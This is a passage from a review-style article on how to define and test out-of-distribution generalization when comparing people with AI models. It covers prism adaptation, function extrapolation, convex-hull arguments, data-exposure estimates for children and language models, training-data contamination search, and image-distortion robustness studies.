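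Any single view through these glasses is ordinary, because people often see a target slightly to their right. The glasses change the link between where the target appears and where the hand must go. In the terms used earlier for models, this is a concept shift, because P(x) hardly changes but P(y | x) does. Under the history definition, the wearer's experience is familiar if φ describes only the view, and new if φ describes the view together with the movement.

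Taking the glasses off is an even harder case for the history definition. *The ability to maintain rhythm is predictive of ADHD diagnosis and profile* describes a procedure with ten pointing trials before the prisms, ten with them and ten after. When people remove the glasses, they typically miss in the opposite direction. Ordinary vision is still in-distribution under the history definition, because they have seen this way all their lives, but it is now out-of-distribution under the performance definition. The experimenter could fix the history definition by giving recent experience extra weight, but would then have to justify the weights.

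Lenses that turn the view upside down are a more drastic change. *The world is upside down* recounts that George Stratton, who built the first such device in the 1890s, had trouble grasping objects and walking, and that tables, chairs and even Stratton's feet seemed to hang. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the world comes to look upright again or the wearer only learns to act in it. In *The myth of upright vision*, Linden, Kallenbach and colleagues (1999) doubt that it comes to look upright. Degenaar, in *Through the inverting glass*, reports on wearing glasses that swap left and right, and traces the dispute to the habit of treating vision as an inner picture that must be either inverted or normal. The dispute is a problem for the familiarity definition, because a wearer who says that things look normal again might mean only that they can now reach for a cup successfully.

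### Extending a curve

In function learning, people learn from examples how one quantity depends on another. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students this way. On each trial, the length of a bar represented an amount of an unknown substance. The student set a second bar to predict how much arousal the substance would cause, and then saw the correct answer. The first bar's scale ran from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used values from 30 to 70.

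One group learned a straight line (y = 2.2x + 30), another a hump (y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12), and a third an exponential curve. The students then predicted 45 new values without feedback, 15 within the training range, 15 below it and 15 above.

By the end of training, predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units on a 250-unit scale. For new values within the training range, the average error was only slightly higher, at 3.2. Outside the range, students' predictions still moved in the right general direction but were less accurate, too low for the straight line and too high for both curves. Near the ends of the scale, where the hump falls almost to zero, the students who extended it on both sides predicted about 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line with the hump's slope at 70 would reach about 77 at 100, so these students may have been extending the curve roughly as a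 line. The model that best fitted the data combines stored examples with straight-line extrapolation.

Individuals differed too. Of the 36 students who learned the hump, 29 extended it at both ends and five only at the low end. The other two repeated answers they had learned in training. Tests within the training range would not have revealed these differences.

The laboratory definition suits this experiment well because the experimenters chose every example and knew where the range ended. But it leaves out what the students already knew. They had certainly seen bars longer than 70 units and learned about straight lines at school. A dissertation on the same kind of task, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when extrapolating, even after learning the training function very well.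 To guard against one source of such knowledge, DeLosh and colleagues repeated the hump condition with a story about plant hormones and height. The results were nearly the same, but changing the story cannot remove what people know about lines.

People have some sense of when they have left the range of their experience. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, cite experiments in which people were less confident when extrapolating than when interpolating. The table shows, for each case, whether the input is out-of-distribution under each definition.

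| Input | History | Laboratory | Familiarity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces studied and tested upside down | Depends on whether orientation counts | No | Yes, they look odd | Yes |
| First trials with displacing prisms | The view no, its link to the hand yes | Yes, if trials without prisms came first | Unclear | Yes |
| First trials after removing the prisms | No | Yes | No, hence the surprise | Yes |
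| Bars longer than any in training | The bar no, its pairing with an answer yes | Yes | Partly, since people feel less sure | For most people |

### Why a drop in performance can't define the test

The performance definition is the easiest to apply, but it is circular when the aim is to measure brittleness. If an input is out-of-distribution only when people do worse on it, then people do worse on every out-of-distribution input, however brittle they are. Some students in DeLosh and colleagues' study closely followed the hump well beyond the training range. By this definition, those students never faced an out-of-distribution test, so their success doesn't count as generalization.

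The circularity also distorts comparisons with models, because the experimenter's choice of test can determine whether people or the model does better. Suppose four changes to a set of photographs lower people's scores by 0, 5, 25 and 30 points, and a model's by 25, 30, 0 and 5. Both people and the model lose 15 points on average. If the experimenter keeps only the two changes that lower people's scores by more than 20 points, people lose 27.5 on average and the model loses 2.5. Keeping only the two that lower the model's score by more than 20 reverses the result.

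Xu and colleagues use a performance definition for a different purpose. They took published data on people naming objects in distorted pictures, and scored each of 65 distortion conditions by how far it lowered human accuracy. An accuracy a becomes ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%, and the score is

(mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

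The mean transformed accuracy on undistorted pictures was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which everyone got 70% correct has a transformed value of 0.85, so its score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. These scores put blur, noise and low contrast on one scale of human difficulty. They also let the experimenter discard pictures that nobody can recognize, since a test of brittleness must leave the task solvable.

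After setting the difficulty, Xu and colleagues compared which pictures people and 31 models got wrong, and which wrong answers they gave. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks (an older design for image models) made more human-like errors than vision transformers (a newer one), but under severe distortion the order reversed. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. Human accuracy fixed the difficulty but not the pattern of errors, so this comparison isn't circular. But human accuracy couldn't also show that people are robust. Turning objects on their side did not significantly lower it, so sideways objects count as close to normal, though they might be a rare view that people handle well. With only four people per condition, the lack of a significant drop is also weak evidence that there was no effect.

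*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) takes the same approach to machines. It proposes counting an image as in-distribution when it is the kind of image on which the model's prediction meets human expectations. This is reasonable for deciding which of a model's answers to reject, but as a measure of brittleness it would fail in the same way, because it classes the model's mistakes as out-of-distribution.

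### The convex hull and the word "extrapolation"

DeLosh and colleagues could say exactly where extrapolation began because their inputs varied along one dimension. The usual extension to more dimensions uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. On a flat board with a pin at each point, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. In general, it contains every weighted average

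λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. An input inside the hull calls for interpolation, and one outside it calls for extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. If a tailor has measured the height of 100 customers, for example, the next customer's height has a 99/101 (about 98%) chance of falling between the shortest and the tallest. With 100 unrelated measurements per customer, the chance of falling within the range on all of them is only (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. Even a customer within every range can be outside the hull, because the hull leaves out most combinations of extreme values.

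Balestriero and colleagues rely on a stronger theorem, which Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N training points are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside their convex hull tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2) / d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

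Balestriero and colleagues found that even if real photographs occupy a much simpler region than all possible pixel values, this doesn't help unless the region is flat. Points along a single winding curve still need an exponentially large sample if the curve bends through many dimensions. They also found that replacing the pixels with the 512 numbers a trained network computes for each image helps little. To test this, they kept a few of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

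| Image collection | 10 numbers kept | 20 numbers kept | 30 numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These test images weren't out-of-distribution in the usual sense, because each collection's test set resembles its training set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are identical. So an input can be outside the hull without being out-of-distribution. If "extrapolate" means going outside the hull, a network does it with almost every new photograph, so the familiar claim that people can extrapolate while networks only interpolate is also wrong.

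Being inside the hull doesn't make an input easy to classify, either. Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each CIFAR test image to the nearest point on the hull. The resulting images looked vague and would be hard for a person to classify, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The original images were outside the hull, but only by 1% to 27% of its diameter. Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore keep the word "extrapolation" but restrict it to images of the kind the model is meant to classify, which excludes an X-ray shown to a model that classifies cars and birds.

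*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines another case, hyperpolation, as estimating values outside the subspace that contains the data. For example, if every training bar has the same thickness, adding longer bars of that thickness would not show a learner what a thicker one would do. Comparisons with people are clearest when they name the variable and its trained range, as in "bars longer than 70", and state whether that variable changed at all in training.

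### Do brains mostly interpolate?

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, claim that brains, like large networks, handle most new inputs by relating them to similar past ones. On this "direct-fit" view, people need few general rules because they have sampled their surroundings densely. Hasson and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that interval accurately but failed when tested beyond it, as far as −15 and 15. When they trained it across the whole wider interval, on an irregular curve that no simple formula described, it also predicted new points there well, because it no longer had to extrapolate.

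Their main human example is faces. The network FaceNet learned from 200 million images of 8 million people, whereas a person knows roughly 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predicted that the same network, trained on 5,000 people and a few million images, would perform more like a human. They also note that people and networks that have seen mainly Western faces do worse on East Asian ones. Yin's results fit this view, since people see many upright faces and few inverted ones. More recently, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* concluded from simulations that direct fit is a viable way of learning to see.

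The convex-hull results rule out reading the claim to mean that new faces lie within the hull of the old ones. A 220-by-220 colour image has 145,200 dimensions, so almost no new face can. Hasson and colleagues mean something looser, such as averaging over near neighbours in a learned description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise describes networks as unfolding the data into a space where local interpolation can suffice. Whether a new face is near an old one then depends on φ, as in the history definition.

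It may also be that nobody's experience is dense enough. *Deep Nets* (2018) estimates that a person sees about a billion images a year, at 30 per second, and calls this large "but not combinatorial". Ten objects that can each be in any of ten positions have ten billion possible arrangements, and seeing each one once would take ten years at that rate. The paper instead favors a model that represents objects and their parts explicitly and can recombine them.

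People also do things that are hard to explain by dense sampling. Most of DeLosh and colleagues' students continued the hump well past the range they had learned, and prism wearers corrected their aim within 60 trials. *How do we generalize?* (2021) notes that people, like other primates, struggle with new regions of a stimulus space unless they rely on explicit rules. Hasson and colleagues accept that deliberate reasoning lets people extrapolate, and they wrote that the networks of the time failed badly at it. Their claim about dense sampling mainly concerns fast, automatic abilities such as recognizing a face.

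The direct-fit view is plausible for those abilities, but it is hard to test on adults because their past experience is unrecorded. A defender can explain any success on a new input by saying the person had experienced something close enough before, and any failure by saying they hadn't. The prediction about FaceNet avoids this problem because the training set is fixed in advance.

### Choosing a definition

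An experimenter should choose a definition that doesn't depend on the scores under comparison, and which one that is varies with the question.

For the deployment question, researchers can usually just describe how the situation changes, such as from day to night, and report how much each learner's performance drops. They need the definition based on a learner's history only to predict performance after another change.

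For the learning question, the laboratory definition is the best starting point, because the experimenter knows what was taught and can teach a model the same thing. It works only to the extent that people's earlier experience doesn't supply the answer, so the experimenter also needs the history definition, with φ fixed before the test. Invented tasks make this easier.

For the mechanism question, an experimenter can use the performance definition to choose pictures of equal difficulty, as long as they then compare the pattern of errors and not the size of the loss.

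Familiarity is too unreliable to define the test for any of the three, but it is easy to measure. An experimenter can ask volunteers afterwards whether they had seen anything like the task before, and report the scores with and without those who said yes.

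## Estimating what people and models have already seen

Volunteers can often say whether they have met a kind of puzzle before, but nobody remembers how many words they heard as a toddler or how many blurred pictures they have seen. Experimenters have to estimate these numbers from recordings of other people's lives or from assumptions about how people spend their waking hours. Developers know exactly how large a model's training set is, but it is harder to find out how much of it resembles the test.

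### Words heard and words read

The best human figures come from small recorders that children wear all day, with software that estimates how many words adults speak nearby. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, adults spoke an average of 17,267 words a day near 84 children, most of them about two years old. At that rate, a child would hear about 6.3 million words a year and 76 million by the age of 12. But the counts for individual children ranged from 4,228 to 34,418 words a day, which would come to between 19 million and 151 million over 12 years. Some of that range presumably comes from day-to-day variation rather than differences between families.

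The software's counts are estimates. In *Predicting developmental outcomes in middle childhood*, they correlated at 0.79 with counts from human transcripts of 64 five-minute excerpts, so they were a fairly good guide to which excerpts contained more speech. But a correlation can't show that the totals are right, because software that missed half the words in every excerpt would correlate just as well. The recorders also picked up every sound within six feet, including adults talking to each other, and families used them only on days when the child wasn't at nursery.

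Other estimates are similar. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years, and *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million by age three. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) assumes 10 million a year. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses a 100-million-word collection to represent experience up to early adolescence. So 10⁸ words by adolescence is a reasonable round number, but it could be wrong by a factor of five for a particular child.

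Developers count a language model's training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with about three words to every four tokens. The open model OLMo 2 learned from 4.6 trillion tokens. Training often passes over the same data several times, so the count depends on whether repeats are included. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts only unique data points, while other researchers count every presentation.

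### Words against bytes

If an adolescent has heard 10⁸ words and a large language model was trained on 10¹³ tokens, the model has received about 100,000 times as much language. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at four or five orders of magnitude.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that children nevertheless receive more data than models do, because they can see. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out a version of the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and has two optic nerves with about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the nerves together carry 2 megabytes a second, and

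57,600,000 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At two bytes per token, the model's 10¹³ tokens take up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about six times as much data. LeCun's version in Le's notes assumes ten bytes per fibre instead of one, which makes the ratio ten times larger.

The first comparison used an adolescent and the second a four-year-old. The table uses the four-year-old throughout, with the estimate of 19 million words.

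| Unit and assumption | Four-year-old | Language model | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 7.5 × 10¹² | Model, about 400,000 times |
| Bytes, 10 per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, about 60 times |
| Bytes, 1 per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ | Child, about 6 times |
| Bytes, 1 megabit per second in all | 7 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | Model, about 3 times |

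The ranking reverses because the child's byte total is nearly all vision, which the word count leaves out. Stored as tokens, the child's 19 million words would take up about 50 megabytes, less than a two-millionth of the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The model's total is all text by either measure.

The last row shows how easily the byte ranking could change. The child comes out ahead only if the optic nerves carry more than about 2.8 megabits a second, and estimates range from roughly 1 to 10. The amount of text is also uncertain. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version of LeCun's argument in which all the text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would make the two totals nearly equal.

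Much of what a child sees is also almost identical to what the child saw a moment before, so the same information could be stored in far fewer bytes. According to Le's notes, LeCun answers that a system needs this redundancy when it learns by predicting one part of its data from another. He may be right, but then the value of a byte depends on how the learner learns, so bytes can't be a neutral unit for comparing learners. Our World in Data advises comparing totals directly only within one domain, such as text with text or images with images.

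### What the totals leave out

Even within one domain, the same amount of data can be worth more to one learner than to another, or more to the same learner later on. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In that model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

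t^κ,

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If every word heard were equally useful and arrived at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had a κ of about 1. The difference is large, but it doesn't all come from better use of words. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and parents can report only the words a child says, so better pronunciation would also raise κ. Frank's result still shows why "words per word learned" isn't a fixed property of a child, and an average over three years doesn't show the slow start.

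Totals also don't measure relevance. Very little of a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours would help with recognizing a pedestrian on a dark road. An experimenter can get a more relevant estimate by multiplying the total by how often the thing being tested occurs. If an unusual word turns up once in every ten million words, someone who has heard 10⁸ words has met it about ten times, while a model trained on 10¹³ tokens has met it some 750,000 times. This assumes the word is equally common in speech and on the web, which the experimenter would have to check.

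Totals also don't distinguish acting from watching, since a child who drops a cup may receive no more bytes than one who watches a video of it. Frank lists social interaction among the possible reasons children need so little language, along with what they already know and the sights and sounds that accompany words. Counting words more carefully wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Searching a training corpus

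When a model's training data is open, a researcher can search it directly for the test items. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and its complete training data, which is 3.2 billion documents for OLMo 2. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds.

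In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of the model's calculation word for word in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the model's output, and this line was a standard formula that a model could have learned from many places.

The same kind of search can check whole benchmarks (standard tests for models). *Infini-gram mini* (2025) covers 45.6 terabytes of text and found non-trivial overlap with 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks.

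Exact search misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the sources of code snippets after their variables were renamed. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Failing to find a test item is therefore only weak evidence that it was new, although finding it proves that it was in the data.

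Finding duplicates is also not enough to measure how much they helped. To do so, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of test problems. On MuSR, a reasoning test, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat. They suggest always reporting a second test from the same field, since a model that had become better at reasoning should improve on both. This is also good advice for comparisons involving people, because someone who has practised one brand of puzzle ought to lose most of the advantage on a different brand.

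### Recognizing distorted pictures

The longest-running attempt to compare human and machine robustness uses altered photographs, and researchers have disputed the role of exposure from the start. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three image networks on 12 kinds of alteration, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and volunteers chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people were more robust to every other alteration, often by a wide margin.

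The researchers then trained new networks on the altered pictures. These networks beat people on the alterations they were trained on, but the skill hardly carried over to other alterations. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look much the same to people, but a network that had learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise fell to chance on uniform noise.

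Geirhos and colleagues accepted that people encounter many distortions, but pointed out that the volunteers had certainly never seen many of these exact ones. They compared the task to recognizing objects through confetti for the first time at a carnival. Their argument holds for the exact distortions, but whether a distortion is new depends on how it is described, as it did with upside-down faces. People don't encounter uniform pixel noise in the street, but most adults have seen things through heavy rain, dirty windows and bad television reception.

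Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models now did better than people on most of them. The biggest improvement came from more training data. Networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million images were far more robust than those trained on about one million. People and models still made mistakes on different images.

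We would expect this result if the networks of 2018 had been trained on too little data. Larger datasets contain more variety, but they also tend to contain more blurred and noisy pictures, so the result didn't settle whether the models had become better at handling new distortions or had already seen these ones in training. There was some evidence of real transfer, since models trained on cropped, recoloured and blurred pictures also did unusually well on uniform noise.

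*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 to see whether people are robust to image distortion only because they have seen so much. Distortion reduced the youngest children's accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults', although the children named fewer objects even in clear pictures (36% of clocks, against 97% for adults). If robustness built up slowly with experience, the youngest should have had much less of it.

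To compare the children's experience with the models', Huber and colleagues multiplied waking time by the rate of new images. They tried four rules, counting a new image every minute, every eight seconds, every second, or every time the eyes settle on a new point (about 2.6 times a second in young children). For a four-year-old with 16,000 waking hours, these rules give about 1 million, 7 million, 58 million and 147 million images. The highest estimate is about 150 times the lowest, a far larger difference than any likely error in the number of hours would cause.

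Even so, people probably need less data than these networks did, but how much less is unknown. Under the most generous counting rule, the 13- to 15-year-olds had seen 779 million images. The network that came closest to them, with about 65% accuracy on the harder pictures, was trained on 7.2 billion image presentations, over nine times as many. Under another way of counting, however, a network trained on 14 million distinct images was about as data-efficient as a six- or seven-year-old.

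The experiment used only photographs whose objects at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments, which favours humans in the comparison. The youngest child already had four years of visual experience, so the results are evidence against slow improvement after that age but can't rule out rapid improvement from experience before it.

### Test-like images in CLIP's training data

Researchers can remove experience from a model and train it again, which makes questions about exposure much easier to answer. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in the training set:

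s_test(t) = max s(t, x), over all training images x.

Here s compares a trained CLIP network's descriptions of two images, and a value of 1 means they match. This is the earlier history definition of out-of-distribution, with a network supplying the description. The measure predicted performance. On a test made of sketches, CLIP was right about 35% of the time when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of the time when the training set contained a near-copy.

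They then removed 8.3 million images from a training collection of about 201 million, taking out every image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. ImageNet is an older, smaller collection of mostly ordinary photographs. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with similar accuracy on photographs, would have scored about 14%. They concluded that close matches weren't the main reason for CLIP's success.

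But they had removed only the closest matches, so they might have removed a sketch of a dog but kept sketches of cats. In the later study, which trained CLIP on natural images alone, Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined a collection pruned in this way for six tests at once and found that at least 6.4% of it was still drawings, paintings and similar images. Removing the whole style had the much larger effect mentioned earlier. When they replaced 13 million of the 57 million natural images with drawings and paintings, CLIP's score on such pictures rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, and its accuracy on natural images barely changed.

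The two results are consistent because CLIP needed plenty of experience with sketches, but didn't need to have seen a similar sketch of the same object. An experimenter who checks only for near-copies of test items would miss this broader experience. Nearly everyone gets the equivalent growing up, from picture books, cartoons and road signs. On a test of drawings, the ordinary web-trained CLIP is therefore a better match for an adult than the version trained on natural images. It would be very hard to find adults whose experience matches that second version's.

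### Distortions made to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, took the opposite approach and changed the test. They found that blur, noise and the other classic distortions are common in web collections, so they designed six artificial ones that should be rare there. One rebuilds a photograph out of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with overlapping shapes. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who classified 11,400 pictures in a laboratory.

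The best model was far ahead of the best person on three of the six distortions, which covered the object with stickers or shapes, or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. On the other three, the best models and the best person did about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest version of one. The lead people had in 2018 had disappeared, even on distortions the models had probably never seen.

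The distortions' novelty is still a matter of degree. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the new pictures were about 70 units from the web data, compared with about 40 for the classic distortions, but that measure also relied on CLIP's descriptions. Li and colleagues also cited the models' lower scores as evidence of novelty, but this defines the test by the drop in performance it is meant to measure. Practice clearly helps, since training one model on the new distortions raised its accuracy on the sticker pictures from 24.6% to 67.4%.

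Nobody measured how new the distortions were to the volunteers. People see partly hidden objects all day, and Li and colleagues note that even infants mentally complete them. Web photographs contain plenty of partly hidden objects too. Each volunteer also saw about 600 test pictures, enough to get used to them, while the models were not updated. Everyday experience and this practice should both have helped the people, so the models' wins on the covered objects are hard to attribute to the volunteers' lack of experience. Those wins are good evidence against the general claim that people cope better with unfamiliar distortions, though they don't show that models would learn better from equal experience.

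A simple check would be to test which distortions people already recognize. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people had to name the distortion in each picture instead of the object. They were right every time on Gaussian blur but only 37.5% of the time on white noise. Those figures are rough because the 256 pictures were spread over 27 distortions. They also measure something narrower than familiarity, since a person may have seen many noisy pictures without knowing what to call the noise. But a short questionnaire like this would take little effort to give to the volunteers being compared with models, and it would provide some information about what they have already seen.

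### Whether evolution counts as training

All these estimates start at birth, which some researchers think is too late. Genetic instructions build circuits that, in at least some species, work before the animal has learned anything. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for the claim that these circuits also make learning fast by strongly favouring certain kinds of it. Most artificial networks start with random connections. On this view, comparing a child's 10⁸ words with a model's 10¹³ tokens leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the child's brain.

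Simulations support the idea that inherited structure can greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that simulated evolution made networks learn about ten times faster, although it didn't improve their performance before learning. A newborn could therefore score poorly on a test and still have inherited structure that helps it learn. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, gave a language model a pattern of connections produced by an evolution-like process, then trained it on 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a person has encountered by adolescence. It performed as well as or better than two closely matched models without the inherited pattern.

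These results show that a head start matters, but not that it works like training data. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) stresses that a genome is not a blueprint of the organism. It guides growth, during which, for example, the brain makes too many connections and later prunes the weak ones. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the four-year-old's 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Our ancestors' eyes took in vastly more data than a genome can store, and nearly all of it left no trace in their genes. Evolution also can't have taught anyone English spelling or what a bicycle looks like.

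What we inherit is limited in size, but it can still be important, because a small amount of well-chosen structure can replace a great deal of data. The limit does make it unreasonable to count everything our ancestors saw as training data. Anyone who did so would also have to count the model's equivalent of ancestry, the decades in which researchers tried out network designs and kept the ones that scored well.

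It makes more sense to count evolution as part of the system, s, as in the earlier formula, than as part of prior experience, e. Comparing only the learning that happens after birth requires a network with a head start comparable to the one evolution gives people, and Kotar and Tuckute's model is an early attempt to build one.

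## Building tests that are new to both

Estimates of what people and models have already seen can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so many experimenters instead try to invent material that neither could have seen. They make up new symbols or words, change a rule in a familiar task, or keep the task but remove the everyday cues that make it easy.

None of these makes a test new in every respect. As with upside-down faces, whether a test counts as new depends on how it is described. The invented word "dax" is new, but people can pronounce it and use it like any other noun. An experimenter therefore has to decide which part of the task should be new and then check that it is.

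### A video game without its cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but did not tell them the goal. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

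| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn as something misleading, such as monsters as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
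| All these object cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

Even in the hardest version, things still fell downwards and the left key still moved the player left. Dubey and colleagues tested changes to physics and controls separately. Turning the game so that gravity pulled sideways raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. Players coped with either change far better than with a screen on which they couldn't tell objects from background. The 20-minute average for the hardest version may be too low, because it leaves out the many people who gave up, and they may have been slower than those who finished.

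To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to make out, whatever the player knew, the researchers made similar changes to a smaller game and trained a program on it that learns by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the world. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could be walked on made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of moves it needed, probably because its network's design already favours treating similar patterns alike. Most of the human slowdown therefore came from being unable to use prior knowledge.

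This is about as close as anyone can get to the score missing earlier, that of an adult without the relevant experience. In a first version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Changing the graphics thus cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining advantage doesn't reflect learning ability alone, because the players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and that games have goals. Hiding a cue also leaves the knowledge behind it intact, so someone who can't see a ladder still knows there may be a way up and looks for one.

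Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another of the researchers' games, 30 people assumed a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Invented words and the practice they require

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used made-up words to test whether people and networks can combine things they learned separately. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. Someone who then learns that "zup" means a yellow circle should be able to work out "zup fep" without having seen it. People gave the expected answer about four times in five. The network did about as well, but only after training on many thousands of similar puzzles, each with its own words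 and rules.

It is reasonable to give a network some practice before the test. Adults have spent their lives learning new words and immediately combining them with old ones such as "twice". Without practice, a network that starts from nothing would have to learn what an instruction is during the test.

But the network's practice was also much closer to the test than anything in the volunteers' ordinary lives, because it had trained on thousands of coloured-circle puzzles from the same generator as the test puzzles. Lake and Baroni also put some typical human mistakes into the practice answers, so the network's human-like errors are weak evidence that it developed a human-like method on its own. Its skill also did not automatically extend to kinds of generalization it hadn't practised.

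The experiment shows that a standard type of network can learn to recombine words, which many researchers had doubted. It can't show that networks learn this as efficiently as people do, because nobody knows how many everyday sentences are equivalent to one practice puzzle. A stricter version would omit one whole kind of rule from the practice. For example, the network might practise rules that repeat a circle, then be tested on one that reverses the order of two circles.

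### A scrambled alphabet

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 could reason by analogy on problems it had not been trained to solve. Some problems used strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problems.

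Alphabetical sequences are extremely common on the web, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar strings. To address this, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, invented an alphabet and also used steps of two letters instead of one. They also tested people, sensibly using the scores only to confirm that the altered problems were valid, not as a standard for GPT-3 to meet.

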